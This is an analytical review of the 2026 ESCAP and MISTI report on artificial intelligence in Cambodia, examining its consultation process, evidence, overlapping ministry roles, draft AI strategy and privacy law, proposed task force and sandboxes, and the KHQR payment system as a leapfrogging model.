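# Cambodia's 2026 AI Governance Report with UN-ESCAP

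## The report and how it was made

*Artificial Intelligence: Empowering Innovation, Ethics and Inclusion in Cambodia* (2025) is a 69-page policy study of how Cambodia could use artificial intelligence (AI) and the obstacles it faces. Cambodia's Ministry of Industry, Science, Technology and Innovation (MISTI) and the UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) jointly produced the study. They launched it on 7 April 2026 at a workshop at the ministry in Phnom Penh, attended by officials, researchers, development partners and company representatives.

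Hem Vanndy, the minister, told the workshop that AI gave Cambodia "a rare opportunity to leapfrog stages of development". He spoke of innovation, ethics and inclusion as three pillars, and said that ethics gives innovation legitimacy and does not hold it back. Jonathan Tsuen Yip Wong, who heads ESCAP's work on innovation, enterprise and investment, warned of "many people—and indeed countries—being left behind as AI scales". He wanted government, universities, companies and development partners to make policy together.

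In its account of the day, MISTI (2026) said the report's main purpose was to guide the people and organisations working on AI in Cambodia towards growth "grounded in ethics, equity, and inclusion". The ministry also called it a strategic framework for AI governance, which overstates its standing because its recommendations are not binding. Press coverage is little help in judging the report. The Star's *Cambodia launches AI report to guide innovation, ethics, inclusion*, a story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, follows the ministry's wording almost line for line.

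### The country and its plans

Cambodia's economy grew by about 7 per cent a year over two decades, and in 2015 the World Bank reclassified the country from low-income to lower-middle-income. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly endorsed Cambodia's departure by 2029 from the UN's list of least developed countries, which receive trade preferences and easier terms of aid. The government wants high-income status by 2050, a difficult goal for an economy that has relied on labour-intensive work such as making garments. This challenge explains much of the official interest in AI. More than half of Cambodians were under 30 at the 2019 census, which the report counts as an advantage, but only about 61 per cent of the population used the internet in 2023.

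ESCAP is one of the UN's five regional commissions. It has 53 member states and offers governments research, training and technical advice. MISTI dates from March 2020 and is responsible for industrial policy, small firms, patents, measurement standards and science. Its minister also chairs the National Council of Science, Technology and Innovation (NCSTI), which brings several ministries together.

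Cambodian ministries had already written many plans before work on the report began. The Pentagonal Strategy (2023–2028) is the government's core economic and social programme, and one of its five parts concerns technology. The Digital Economy and Society Policy Framework 2021–2035 sets out a nationwide digital system, while the Digital Government Policy 2022–2035 covers online public services. The Science, Technology and Innovation Roadmap 2030 aims to raise public and private investment in those fields to 1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030. The National Research Agenda, launched in 2023, has eight missions that range from local food production to digital health services.

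ESCAP gave technical support for both the roadmap and the research agenda, so the report assesses AI against goals that its publishers helped to set. It covers what AI could do for each of the eight missions but does not examine whether they are the right ones.

### Authors, sessions and participants

The report's two named authors are Rafael Torquato Cruz, a community manager in ESCAP's innovation section, and Pagnarith Srun, a deputy director general at MISTI. Their superiors at both institutions, including Wong, supervised the work. The named reviewers are three ESCAP and MISTI officials, a freelance consultant on digital transformation and four Cambodian students of data science, AI or cybersecurity. None is an outside specialist in AI policy. According to a disclaimer, the authors are responsible for the opinions, figures and errors, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of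 the UN.

The material came mostly from the Community of Practice on Artificial Intelligence (COPAI), a consultation project that ESCAP and MISTI ran from late 2024 to mid-2025. COPAI held twelve "hub" sessions with about 150 officials, business people, development partners and students. In the first phase, the organisers worked with senior MISTI officials on concepts and a national vision, sketched a first blueprint for an AI strategy and collected experts' reactions. Later sessions each covered one theme, such as young people, Buddhist ethics, the economy or cooperation with the rest of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ESCAP's *Human Capital Development for AI* announces the tenth session, a webinar on workforce skills, and its *Integrating an Inclusive Lens into AI Innovation* announces the twelfth. Student volunteers also built prototypes on the ministry's computing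 platform, and the project adopted a code of conduct modelled on the Five Precepts of Buddhism.

Comparing the finished report with the ministry's plans during the consultation gives some idea of how much the consultation changed. On 10 March 2025, with the sessions still under way, NCSTI and ESCAP hosted a public forum for about 200 people. *Cambodia Prepares to Harness Potential, Mitigate Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a story by the state news agency AKP, lists eight areas on which the ministry was then working: productivity, research, skills, digital infrastructure, international cooperation, AI in the public sector, AI literacy and inclusive innovation. The finished report has ten sets of recommendations, eight of which match the March list. The two additions are an ethics framework and a commitment to open AI systems that independent testers can check.

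Most of the report's structure was therefore in place before COPAI had finished consulting, and the remaining sessions filled in the details. The report acknowledges this and calls the method "prototyping", in which discussion reshapes an early draft. The sessions may have prompted the two additions, especially since one dealt with Buddhist ethics, but AKP described the eight areas as a first phase, so the ministry may have already planned the other two. AKP also presented COPAI as the means of developing Cambodia's national AI strategy, a task that now belongs to the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications.

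Besides the sessions, Torquato Cruz and Srun held interviews and read policy documents, academic work and news. They used two earlier surveys as baselines, one that ESCAP and MISTI published in 2021 on Cambodia's innovation system and one that MISTI published in 2023 on AI.

The analysis uses two frameworks. The first treats a country's capacity to innovate as a system made up of firms, universities, investors, regulators and civil society, the rules they work under, and the flows of knowledge, people, money and data among them. On this view, a good laboratory achieves little if no company can use its results, so the analyst looks for weak connections between institutions as well as weak institutions. The accompanying diagram comes from a 2001 evaluation of Norway's research council. The second framework is a set of 2020 ESCAP guidelines for judging whether innovation policy includes people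 who usually miss out.

The report also uses a strict definition of innovation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Eurostat, which counts a new product or process only once it is on the market or in use. By that standard, several of the report's showcase projects are not innovations yet. For instance, the power-grid company VP.Start was still exploring how to add AI to its products in early 2025.

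An annex to the report lists 58 organisations that took part, 38 of them Cambodian. The Cambodian organisations are 16 ministries and other state bodies, 11 universities and colleges, and 11 listed under business, startups and civil society, most of which are companies, training providers or entrepreneurs' groups. The foreign participants include AI Singapore, that country's national AI programme, and a Buddhist monastery in Australia. Organisations were listed even if they took part only once, so the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

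The list omits the ministries of education, health and environment, although three of the eight research missions (quality education, digital health and carbon neutrality) fall largely to them. It also omits the Ministry of Economy and Finance, which controls the budget, though a startup centre under that ministry took part. The list contains no human rights organisation, disabled people's organisation or trade union. Yet the report suggests that the Cambodian Center for Human Rights could watch for abuses of AI and that the Cambodian Disabled People's Organization could press for accessible design. The report also cites a 2016 warning from the International Labour Organization that automation put 88 per cent of Cambodia's textile, clothing and footwear workers at high risk of losing their jobs. Nobody on the list represents those workers directly, except perhaps the labour ministry.

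The annex omits VP.Start, which the report describes as an interviewee, although the acknowledgements promise a complete list. The interviewers may also have spoken to a union or a health official without recording it. There is even less information on gender. COPAI aimed for 40 per cent women, and Torquato Cruz and Srun write that its open and online formats brought more women in, but they don't give the share it reached. At the March forum, Jo Scheuer, the UN's resident coordinator in Cambodia, said the audience's gender balance needed to shift "slightly" towards 50/50, according to the published text of his speech, *Workshop on "Prepare Cambodia for Artificial Intelligence"*.

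The favourable account of COPAI comes from inside the project. Torquato Cruz (2025) drew seven lessons from the sessions in a companion policy brief, *Applying an Inclusive Lens to Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, and the report reprints them. One is that mapping the people who work on AI also strengthens the field, because they discover one another in the process. This is plausible, and the report mentions mentoring relationships that formed between students and officials, but it gives no count of partnerships or projects that continued after the sessions.

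### The argument

AI, on the authors' account, is a technology with uses in almost every industry, and much of it consists of software that a latecomer can copy and adapt cheaply. Cambodia has a young population and policies that already favour digital technology. AI could therefore raise output on farms and in factories, improve public services and help the country into better-paid kinds of work. What prevents this, in the report's analysis, is a set of five "systemic challenges":

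1. Money is short: Cambodia spent 0.09 per cent of GDP on research and development in 2022, far below the ASEAN average.
2. Skilled people are scarce, because universities turn out few AI specialists, some of those emigrate, and few women study science and engineering.
3. AI developers have little Khmer-language data to work with, so Cambodians may come to depend on foreign systems that fit their needs badly.
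4. Governance is at an early stage, with digital responsibilities scattered across ministries and a personal data protection law long delayed.
5. Universities, companies and government have weak links with one another, so research seldom turns into products.

The proposed solution is a national strategy that favours cheap, suitable tools over expensive ones, directs them to the research missions and a few other priorities, and draws its ethics from Cambodian Buddhism as well as international standards.

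Torquato Cruz and Srun call the five challenges mutually reinforcing, and their second chapter makes a fair case for this. Without a privacy law, agencies and firms hesitate to share data, which keeps Khmer datasets small. Low research spending leaves universities short of computing power, so researchers turn to foreign partners or cloud services. But a government with little money still needs to know where to start. The chapter ends by calling for priority to "foundational elements", but the ones it names are skills, data, infrastructure, links between institutions, and governance, which repeat nearly the whole list of challenges.

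### The evidence

The report acknowledges that its main difficulty is the scarcity of data on AI in Cambodia. It relies instead on consultations, expert opinion, comparison with other countries, and general statistics on science and digital technology. This is a reasonable way to study something that few people have measured. It works best where participants knew first-hand about things that national statistics would not show. For example, people involved in building the national computing infrastructure reported that Cambodia cannot directly buy the most powerful AI chips from the main suppliers, because of export controls and the vendors' own compliance policies.

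The method is weaker on culture. Unnamed stakeholders said that Cambodian schools teach students to apply known patterns and seldom to create new ones, and that investors treat anything the law does not expressly allow as forbidden. Both claims may be right, but the report gives no numbers for either, so a reader cannot tell how many participants held these views.

The numbers that do exist need to be read with care. According to one boxed case, 84 per cent of students and 67 per cent of teachers already used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. But these people had come to workshops on generative AI in three cities, so the figures cannot be taken to represent Cambodian students and teachers in general, least of all those in villages with poor connections.

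Several other figures are old. The share of university staff with doctorates, 3 per cent, dates from 2015–16, and the share of research money from foreign sources, about 35 per cent, from 2015. The report compares Cambodia's 30 researchers per million people with a recent ASEAN average of about 1,240 but gives no year for the Cambodian figure. The overall picture these statistics give is probably still right, since gaps that wide do not close quickly, but they are a poor baseline for measuring progress.

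A more serious problem is that the regional economic figures are old. The projection that AI could add $1 trillion to ASEAN's GDP by 2030 comes from a study that the consultancy Kearney and the Singaporean investor EDBI published in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. AKP repeated the projection in its story on the March 2025 forum. The report also relies on the 2020 study when it states, in the present tense, that 80 per cent of businesses in the region are at an early stage of adopting AI. Elsewhere, the report cites a 2023 publication for the number of ASEAN countries that had national AI strategies "as of 2025".

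Some of the report's sources are promotional. For its points about AI in electricity grids and factory inspection, the report cites web pages from BytePlus, a company that sells AI services, including one titled "Best AI tools for manufacturing in Cambodia". The source for its claim that AI can make renewable-energy forecasts up to 31 per cent more accurate appears, from its file name, to be a research project's roll-up display banner. The boxed case studies rely heavily on what companies publish or tell interviewers about themselves. As a result, the report repeats the robotics firm AI Farm's mission to automate 750,000 small Cambodian factories without discussing whether it is feasible. Other parts are better sourced, such as the chapter on ministries and policies, which relies largely on official documents. The report is therefore a better guide to what Cambodian institutions are doing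 than to what AI would achieve for them.

More than a dozen links in the PDF carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses in its answers so that site owners can see where their visitors come from. Someone evidently copied the links from those answers. The tags are not evidence of who wrote the text, and many of the tagged pages are good sources, including news stories and ESCAP's own blog. Hurried editing shows more clearly in a passage on venture capital that appears twice in a row and a sentence on university reform that breaks off halfway and starts again.

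The consultations ended in mid-2025, the latest access date in the report's web citations is 23 November 2025, and the launch came four and a half months after that. Some of the report's information was old by then. It describes the lack of a privacy law "as of early 2025", gives 2025 as the expected opening date for the national data centre, and describes the rollout of 5G mobile networks as waiting for a master plan. MISTI's account of the launch includes no update on any of these.

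## Who decides on AI in Cambodia

Officials and journalists use the phrase "AI governance" for four kinds of document with very different legal force. A study describes a situation and recommends action. A strategy sets out what a government plans to do and which ministry will do it. An ethics guideline recommends how people should build and use AI. A law sets requirements for building and using AI that a court or regulator can enforce with penalties. To identify which kind a document is, it usually helps to check who issued it, whom it binds, when it takes effect, and what happens to anyone who ignores it.

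Cambodia's new law on online fraud is a useful contrast with the report because the two appeared at about the same time. The Phnom Penh Post reported that the National Assembly passed the 24-article law by 112 votes to none. An interior ministry official later dated the law to April 2026, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Expands Digital Evidence Sharing in Global Crackdown on Tech Fraud* (2026).

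| Document | Who issued it | Whom it binds | From what date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study: the ESCAP and MISTI report | Two named authors, through the UN and MISTI | Nobody | Launched 7 April 2026 | None |
| Strategy: the national AI strategy | The government, with the telecommunications ministry in the lead | Ministries and agencies, once adopted | Still a draft in July 2026 | None for the public |
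| Ethics guideline: ASEAN's guide to AI | ASEAN's digital ministers | Nobody; companies may choose to follow it | February 2024 | None |
| Law: the law on technology-based fraud | Parliament | Everyone in Cambodia | April 2026 | Criminal penalties |

ESCAP's report carries a disclaimer that its authors' views "do not necessarily reflect the views of the United Nations", so a Cambodian official can't cite it as the UN's position. The disclaimer is common in UN publications and isn't a sign that anyone at the UN disagreed with the contents. Pagnarith Srun holds a post at MISTI, but that doesn't make his recommendations the ministry's policy.

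The report's recommendations are advice that the government is free to decline, though some are worded like orders. The executive summary refers to "mandating" an approach in which developers consider ethics from the design stage, and to launching a "national mission" to collect Khmer text. It also says that Cambodia needs a national strategy and offers the report as a "blueprint" for one, so it treats the strategy as a separate document.

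Cambodia can make advice binding in several ways. A minister can issue a *prakas*, a regulation that binds people within that ministry's field. The prime minister can sign a sub-decree, which ranks above a *prakas*, and parliament can pass a law. Launching a report at a workshop does not make it binding. Hem Vanndy could issue a *prakas* to put the report into force only on matters within MISTI's field, and much of AI policy falls outside it.

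### Two ministries and two UN assessments

MISTI and NCSTI, the council that its minister chairs, lead on research and innovation. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (MPTC) and the Digital Economy and Society Council, also an interministerial body, lead on the national AI strategy. These responsibilities overlap because MPTC does a good deal of research and innovation as well as running digital government.

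Chea (2026), in *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, reports the achievements MPTC listed at the start of the year. The ministry had drafted the AI strategy, a personal data protection law and a cybersecurity law, and had put a translation tool and a national AI platform online. It also listed the launch of a national AI research centre, which is hard to separate from MISTI's field, and was preparing a national data centre and a Khmer large language model. MISTI gave students computing power for the prototypes they built during the COPAI sessions, although digital infrastructure is mostly MPTC's responsibility.

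Torquato Cruz and Srun call the result "dynamic but fragmented", with ministries, universities and companies working in silos. A project that needs several ministries can stall because each can reasonably wait for the others to act. For example, a Cambodian company building a tool that reads chest X-rays for provincial hospitals might look to MISTI for research money and measurement standards, to MPTC for rules on storing patients' data, to the health ministry for clinical approval and to the finance ministry for the terms on which a public hospital can buy the tool.

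Dividing responsibility for AI among ministries is normal, and a health ministry ought to have the main say over medical software. Criticism of this division is justified only where nobody can settle an overlap, or where two offices do the same work without combining it. Such duplication has plainly happened, and the report itself is the best example.

While ESCAP was studying Cambodia's readiness for AI with MISTI, UNESCO was doing the same with another ministry, MPTC. UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) examines Cambodia under five headings: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. MPTC and the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology led the work on the Cambodian side, and the ministry also designed and printed the report.

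Both studies found some fragmentation of roles, no finished AI strategy, low research spending and too few people with advanced AI skills. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though officials supplied much of the material for each study and would have brought the same complaints to both. The remedies also overlap. UNESCO describes Cambodia as already working on AI ethics guidelines, while the ESCAP and MISTI report recommends a National AI Ethics Framework. Developers could eventually face two official statements of AI ethics from two ministries.

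In March 2025, the state news agency described a MISTI consultation on the national strategy, but by the time the report came out, responsibility for the strategy also seemed to have moved to MPTC. This could reflect a reporter's loose phrasing, or it could mean that the ministries had not yet agreed on who was responsible, which would fit the other evidence.

### The strategy and the laws in late 2026

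MPTC had a draft of the national AI strategy by mid-January 2026, almost three months before Hem Vanndy launched the report. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Ready to Work with China and Global Partners* (2026), Prime Minister Hun Manet told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that adoption of the strategy was forthcoming and that it aimed for higher productivity in "foundational sectors", a better quality of life, and sustainable and inclusive growth. The government appears not to have adopted it by early December.

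The timing limits what the report could still change. The sessions may have influenced the strategy earlier, through the officials who attended them. The report also uses the strategy's language about using AI to make the "foundational sectors" of the economy more efficient, but that phrase is common in Cambodian planning, so it is weak evidence of influence. Once the government publishes the strategy, readers can test this better by checking whether it contains the report's more distinctive proposals, such as the Task Force.

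The Personal Data Protection Law is also a draft. A general privacy law usually sets out when an organisation may collect and use information about people, lets those people see and correct it, names a regulator and fixes penalties. Cambodia has only pieces of this, such as the data security duties in its 2019 e-commerce law. On 5 August MPTC held a workshop to check the draft with other ministries, companies, universities, development partners and civil society groups before it continued through the legal procedure, Agence Kampuchea Presse (2026) reported in Khmer. The draft then needs approval by the cabinet, votes in the National Assembly, review by the Senate and the king's signature.

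At the workshop, a secretary of state from MPTC argued that data protection is a foundation for responsible AI as well as a matter of privacy. He added that a law begins to take effect in practice while officials are still drafting it, because the people they consult start to prepare. This is partly true, since a company that has read the draft can begin to sort out its records. But that doesn't help patients or borrowers whose data has already leaked, because the regulator they would complain to doesn't exist yet. In Kiripost's *Experts Warn Personal Data Exposure Can Increase Online Scam Risks*, digital specialists describe Cambodians' data as scattered and poorly guarded.

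The cybersecurity law has moved at about the same pace. MPTC listed it as a draft in January, and in July Hun Manet said the government was finalising it together with the privacy law. MPTC's January list did not include a general AI law. As far as public statements show, Cambodia is ending 2026 with two finished studies of its AI readiness but no adopted AI strategy, privacy law or cybersecurity law.

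Cambodia still rose in the best-known international ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index compiled by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. It went from 145th in 2024 to 118th of 195 countries in 2025, which MPTC called "remarkable progress", according to Chea. The rise did not come from having the strategy or the two laws in force. The ministry based its hopes for a better rank on the data centre and the Khmer language model, neither of which would give anyone rights or duties.

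### A task force, sandboxes and light-touch rules

Torquato Cruz and Srun propose a high-level National AI Task Force to bring the ministries together under a single vision for the country. They place it in their recommendation on private-sector productivity, which reflects its main purpose of getting companies, especially small ones, to use AI. Supervising those companies is a secondary purpose.

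Somebody has to decide which ministry answers the company with the X-ray tool. A Task Force with that power could also give foreign investors one office to approach and Cambodian diplomats one position to defend. One objection is that Cambodia already has two councils meant to coordinate ministries, NCSTI and the Digital Economy and Society Council, and a Task Force would add a third body.

The Task Force would help only if it could overrule the people it coordinates. To settle a dispute between Hem Vanndy and the telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, its chair would have to outrank both, which in practice means the prime minister or a deputy prime minister. It would also need some control over budgets, and the finance ministry is missing from the list of organisations consulted for the report. UNESCO instead recommends a governance structure that includes people from outside government.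 That might produce better advice, but outsiders can't make one minister give way to another, and Cambodia may need that authority more than another forum.

In the report's summary, the Task Force's main tool is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under relaxed or specially clarified rules. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016. For example, a company might apply to use phone records to decide which farmers should get small loans. The regulator could let it serve 500 borrowers for six months, on condition that a loan officer reviews every refusal and the company reports its mistakes. At the end, the regulator could license the product, change the rules for all lenders or close the trial.

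A limited trial is useful in a country with few specialists because officials learn about a technology from a real case before they write rules for everyone. The firm learns what the regulator will accept, and a bad product harms at most 500 people instead of half a million.

But a sandbox relaxes rules, and Cambodia has few rules on AI to relax. A lender must already obey financial regulations, but there is no AI law covering how it scores borrowers and no general privacy law covering the data it collects from a borrower's phone. Such a lender might see little reason to volunteer for supervision that its competitors can avoid.

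The answer may be that, as the report observes, Cambodian investors treat anything the law doesn't expressly allow as forbidden. If that is right, a product that no law mentions looks risky to an investor, and a written permit from a regulator is useful even if it waives no rules. A Cambodian sandbox would then be valuable for giving written permission, which is nearly the opposite of what a British one does.

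The same observation raises a problem for the report's approach to regulation, which is "light-touch" rules for most AI and firmer standards for high-risk uses. There are good reasons for this approach. Most uses of AI, such as a shop's chatbot or a translation tool, can do little harm, and a state with few inspectors should send them to hospitals and banks first. Heavy paperwork would also burden small Cambodian firms more than foreign companies, which could hire lawyers to handle it.

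"Light-touch" is ambiguous because it can mean either having few rules or having rules that are easy to meet. If investors do assume that anything the rules don't mention is prohibited, having few rules would deter them, while a short, clear rule that a startup can satisfy in an afternoon would attract them. The government could, for example, publish a list of low-risk uses that need no approval and name an office to confirm doubtful cases in writing. This would make compliance easy for firms but still require a fair amount of work from the state.

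The observation about investors has no numbers behind it, so it is unclear how much weight it can bear. Investors who turn down a startup because the market is too small may find it politer to blame the law. On the other hand, the claim counts against the policy the report favors, and people tend not to invent evidence against their own position. Asking a few dozen investors which deals they had refused, and why, would do much to settle the question. Until someone does, clear permission is the safer choice, because it would do little harm if the claim were wrong.

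Deciding which uses are high-risk is harder. A clinic's chatbot that books appointments is harmless, but if patients start describing their symptoms and it answers, it becomes a medical tool without anyone deciding that it should. The loan app is clearly high-risk in Cambodia, where many small borrowers pledge their land titles as security, so a family can lose its farm because of a wrong score. Standards for such an app might require tests for error, human review and an explanation for each borrower. A borrower can challenge a score only if she can find out what data went into it, a right that privacy laws normally provide. Sandbox permits could require individual firms to disclose this data, but that would protect only the people inside a trial. This is a strong reason to finish the Personal Data Protection Law before opening many sandboxes.

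UNESCO's assessment takes a stricter position on regulation than MISTI's report. Its foreword says the agency's global standard on AI ethics rests on the belief that light-touch regulation "is insufficient", and calls for capable governments with the laws and institutions to match. Chea Vandeth, Cambodia's telecommunications minister, signed that foreword, but somebody at UNESCO presumably wrote it. It is almost word for word the same as a second foreword signed by Lidia Brito, a UNESCO official, and it refers to a vision "that we share at UNESCO" and thanks the Cambodian government for its cooperation. The minister was willing to put his name to the view, but his signature is little evidence that he rejects the approach MISTI's report recommends.

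The two studies also differ less in practice than the foreword suggests. UNESCO's recommendations for Cambodia include "flexible regulation frameworks", and the ESCAP and MISTI report calls for standards where the stakes are high. They differ more over what should come first. UNESCO wants Cambodia to finish the strategy, define the institutions and pass the missing laws, while the other report puts experiments by companies first on its list.

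UNESCO also found that Cambodia has no specific law on how public bodies buy AI, and it recommends a review of procurement. A government can refuse to buy a system unless the seller allows independent tests, keeps records and accepts responsibility for errors. These conditions would bind only companies that want public contracts, but in health, schooling and policing they would cover many of the systems with the most power over people. Ministries could write them into contracts before the draft laws reach parliament.

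### The fear of becoming a rule-taker

Torquato Cruz and Srun warn that Cambodia could become a "rule-taker", a country that has to follow standards written by others, which may not fit its values. This can happen without pressure from any foreign government. The European Union's AI Act covers companies outside Europe that sell AI systems there, so a Cambodian exporter would have to obey a law that no Cambodian voted on. More often, the rules come with imported products. A ministry that buys a foreign model also gets the developer's decisions about what the model will refuse to answer and where users' data goes.

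The report links this danger to the scattering of digital responsibilities across ministries, which is only a partial explanation. Ministries that disagree will send weak or conflicting messages to a negotiation, so one agreed position would be better. But a small economy with no major AI developer would have little influence over world standards even if its ministries agreed.

Adopting a rule from abroad can also save years of drafting and help local firms sell to countries that use the same rule. Something like this is already happening with the privacy law. A representative of the EU's delegation in Cambodia presided over the August workshop alongside MPTC's secretary of state, and the ministry says the drafters studied other countries' experience. Nobody seems to regard this as a loss of sovereignty. Cambodia should worry instead about borrowing a rule that assumes institutions it lacks,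 such as an independent and well-staffed data regulator.

Cambodia's formal say over AI is probably greatest within ASEAN, because the association decides by consensus. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025. The 2024 guide is a voluntary handbook, mainly for companies, based on seven principles that include transparency, fairness, security and accountability. It recommends that companies decide how closely a human should supervise each system according to how likely and how severe the harm would be. The 2025 guide covers problems that chatbots and image generators made worse, such as false answers, deepfakes and the copying of protected work. Neither guide contains penalties. Much of the 2024 guide follows a framework that Singapore had already written for its own companies, so ASEAN's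 members did not all shape it equally, but UNESCO credits Cambodia with taking an active part in ASEAN's discussions.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is broader and more demanding of governments. All 193 member states at the time adopted it in November 2021. It bases principles such as accountability and privacy on human rights, human dignity and protection of the environment, and proposes policies to put those principles into effect. It isn't a treaty, and a state that ignores it faces no sanction. UNESCO follows up with the readiness assessment, which shows a government where its laws and institutions fall short. Cambodia has therefore endorsed both a regional guide that relies on companies to comply voluntarily and a global text from an organisation that thinks light regulation has failed. The government has never had to choose between them because neither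 is binding.

Cambodia became much more active abroad on AI in 2026. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July, with more than 4,000 delegates from over 170 countries. Chea Vandeth spoke there for the prime minister and made five points, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Geneva Global Dialogue* (2026). He called for rules that encourage innovation people can trust, regulators who deal with threats before they do damage, and a role for companies, universities, civil society and citizens in making policy. He also asked governments to share information and track AI incidents, and technology firms to cooperate openly with governments.

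The second point is hard to reconcile with light-touch regulation, because preventing harm means inspecting systems before people use them, which takes more staff than waiting for complaints. Chea Vandeth's ministry is drafting the strategy and the laws, so his preference matters more than the report's recommendations. But he was speaking to diplomats, and the speech did not commit his ministry to anything. Setting up a Cambodian register of AI incidents would be an inexpensive way for him to show that he meant what he said.

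His meetings the next day showed another way a small country can have some influence. He told Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, about verify.gov.kh, a state platform for checking whether documents are genuine. Gill praised the platform and invited Cambodia to present it through the UN, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Advances Digital Multilateralism through Regional and Global Partnerships* (2026). Other governments may copy a working system even if they would never have asked Cambodia to help write a standard.

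Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, Chea Vandeth was in Shanghai to sign the agreement that set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. He signed with the government's approval, according to the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications' *Minister Chea Vandeth Represents Cambodia as a Signatory to the Agreement* (2026). Cambodia is one of the organisation's 29 founding members, as Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026) reports. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and its declared purpose is the safe, fair and responsible development of AI through international cooperation.

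Hun Manet called Cambodia's position "inclusive neutrality" in his speech the next day. He said AI should be a bridge between countries and not a "fault line". Neutrality makes sense for a government that takes European help with its privacy law and advice from two UN bodies, and that signed an AI agreement with China in 2025. It is harder to maintain when choosing equipment, because a country that builds its computing on one supplier's chips and cloud will find it expensive to switch, whatever organisations it belongs to. During the same visit, Chea Vandeth discussed infrastructure with Huawei, ZTE, China Telecom and Alibaba, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia’s Minister Explores AI Advancements, Deepens Tech Ties in Shanghai* (2026).

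In November, two commissions of the National Assembly considered the bill to approve the agreement, questioned Chea Vandeth and gave the bill their full support. A 13 November story by the Khmer-language news outlet CEN (2026) presents membership as a chance for Cambodia to help shape AI governance from the start and no longer just use the technology. This argument for joining reflects a concern also raised in the report, that Cambodia will have to follow AI rules made by others.

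The argument has some merit, since founding members can influence an organisation's first rules and appointments more easily than countries that join later. But Cambodia will be one of 29 in a body that China proposed and hosts, and it will need people who can read a technical draft and object to a clause in time. Cambodia has few such specialists, and they would have to cover ASEAN, the UN and the Shanghai body while also finishing the country's own laws. When CEN published its story, the bill still had to go through the Assembly's standing committee and a full vote. It had reached that stage within four months of the signing, well ahead of the much older plan for a privacy law.

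## Leapfrogging with scarce money, computing and skills

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first using the older ones. Many households in Asia and Africa, for example, got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. Hem Vanndy spoke of leapfrogging at the launch, and the economic case in ESCAP's report depends on it. Torquato Cruz and Srun define it as a strategy in which latecomers, whether countries, cities or single firms, skip intermediate stages and adopt a way of working that raises output or gives them new abilities.

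They think AI suits latecomers unusually well. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with a sixth premise added because the conclusion needs it:

1. AI is useful in almost every industry, so a country can adopt it without betting on a single one.
2. AI consists mostly of software, which costs little to copy, and firms can rent computing over the internet instead of buying machines.
3. Adapting an existing model to local conditions is often more useful than inventing a new one, and Cambodians know their own soils, diseases and language best.
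4. AI tools let a small team do work that used to take a large one, which the report calls "capability compression".
5. Technical standards and business models are still unsettled, so a latecomer can choose a niche.
6. Cambodia has, or can soon get, the people, money and equipment to put AI to use.

If all six hold, Cambodia can use AI to skip stages of economic development. Torquato Cruz and Srun argue for the first five but only touch on the sixth, when they write that cheap software spreads quickly once "local capability is in place".

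The claim about local adaptation is probably the strongest. A company in California has little reason to study the pests of Cambodian cashew trees, so a Cambodian team with a few thousand good photographs could build a tool nobody else offers. But the foreign company stays away because the market is small and poor, and the Cambodian team would have to make a living in the same market. Torquato Cruz and Srun admit elsewhere that it is hard to build a business on tools for people with low incomes.

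Being able to copy technology cheaply helps Cambodia, but it helps Vietnam and Bangladesh just as much. If every garment exporter in Asia buys the same scheduling software, Cambodian factories will waste less time but face the same competition. Cheap copying is therefore a good reason to think AI could make Cambodians richer, but a much weaker reason to expect Cambodia to gain on its neighbours, which is another hope expressed in the report.

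The claim about small teams has held up. AI agents now write, test and repair software with far less help than they needed when the consultations ended in mid-2025. Small Cambodian firms can use these agents, but so can larger rivals, and someone still has to notice when a program does the wrong thing. The claim about open niches looks weaker, because one niche the report suggests is labelling data for industrial AI, which AI increasingly does itself.

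### The payment code as a model

The report's model case is KHQR, a standard for QR code payments that the National Bank of Cambodia, the central bank, launched in July 2022. A noodle seller can print one code that customers of any participating bank or payment app can scan, so the seller doesn't need a card terminal. KHQR works with Bakong, a system the central bank started in October 2020 for moving money between banks and payment apps.

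Use of Bakong has grown fast. The totals in AKP's *Bakong System Sees Surge in Riel and U.S. Dollar Transactions in 2025* (2026) add up to about 1.3 billion payments for 2025. In the first half of 2026, Bakong handled about 1 billion, worth $135.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia's Bakong mobile payment platform processes 135.8 bln USD* (2026). The number of payments in riel, the national currency, more than doubled from a year earlier. AKP's *Cambodia Expands Cross-Border QR Payment Linkages with Five Countries in ASEAN* (2026) reports that the central bank has also linked the QR code to payment networks in Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

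Torquato Cruz and Srun write that KHQR quickly brought many Cambodians into the financial system. The published figures can't confirm this, because they count accounts rather than people and don't separate first-time account holders from people who already had accounts. Xinhua reports 38 million Bakong accounts, about twice the country's population. The Phnom Penh Post reported that there were about 30 million linked accounts at the end of 2024 but only 642,500 account holders registered to use Bakong. Ledger Insights, a trade publication, explains that the gap arises because a payment company can serve thousands of customers' wallets through a couple of bank accounts.

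The National Bank of Cambodia's *Annual report 2025 on the payment system in Cambodia* puts digital payments at about 16 times GDP, but this total also needs care because it counts the same dollar each time it moves between accounts. The growth figures are more informative. The number of payments rose by 65 per cent in 2025 and their value by only 14 per cent, so the average payment got smaller, as one would expect if people had started to use their phones for everyday shopping.

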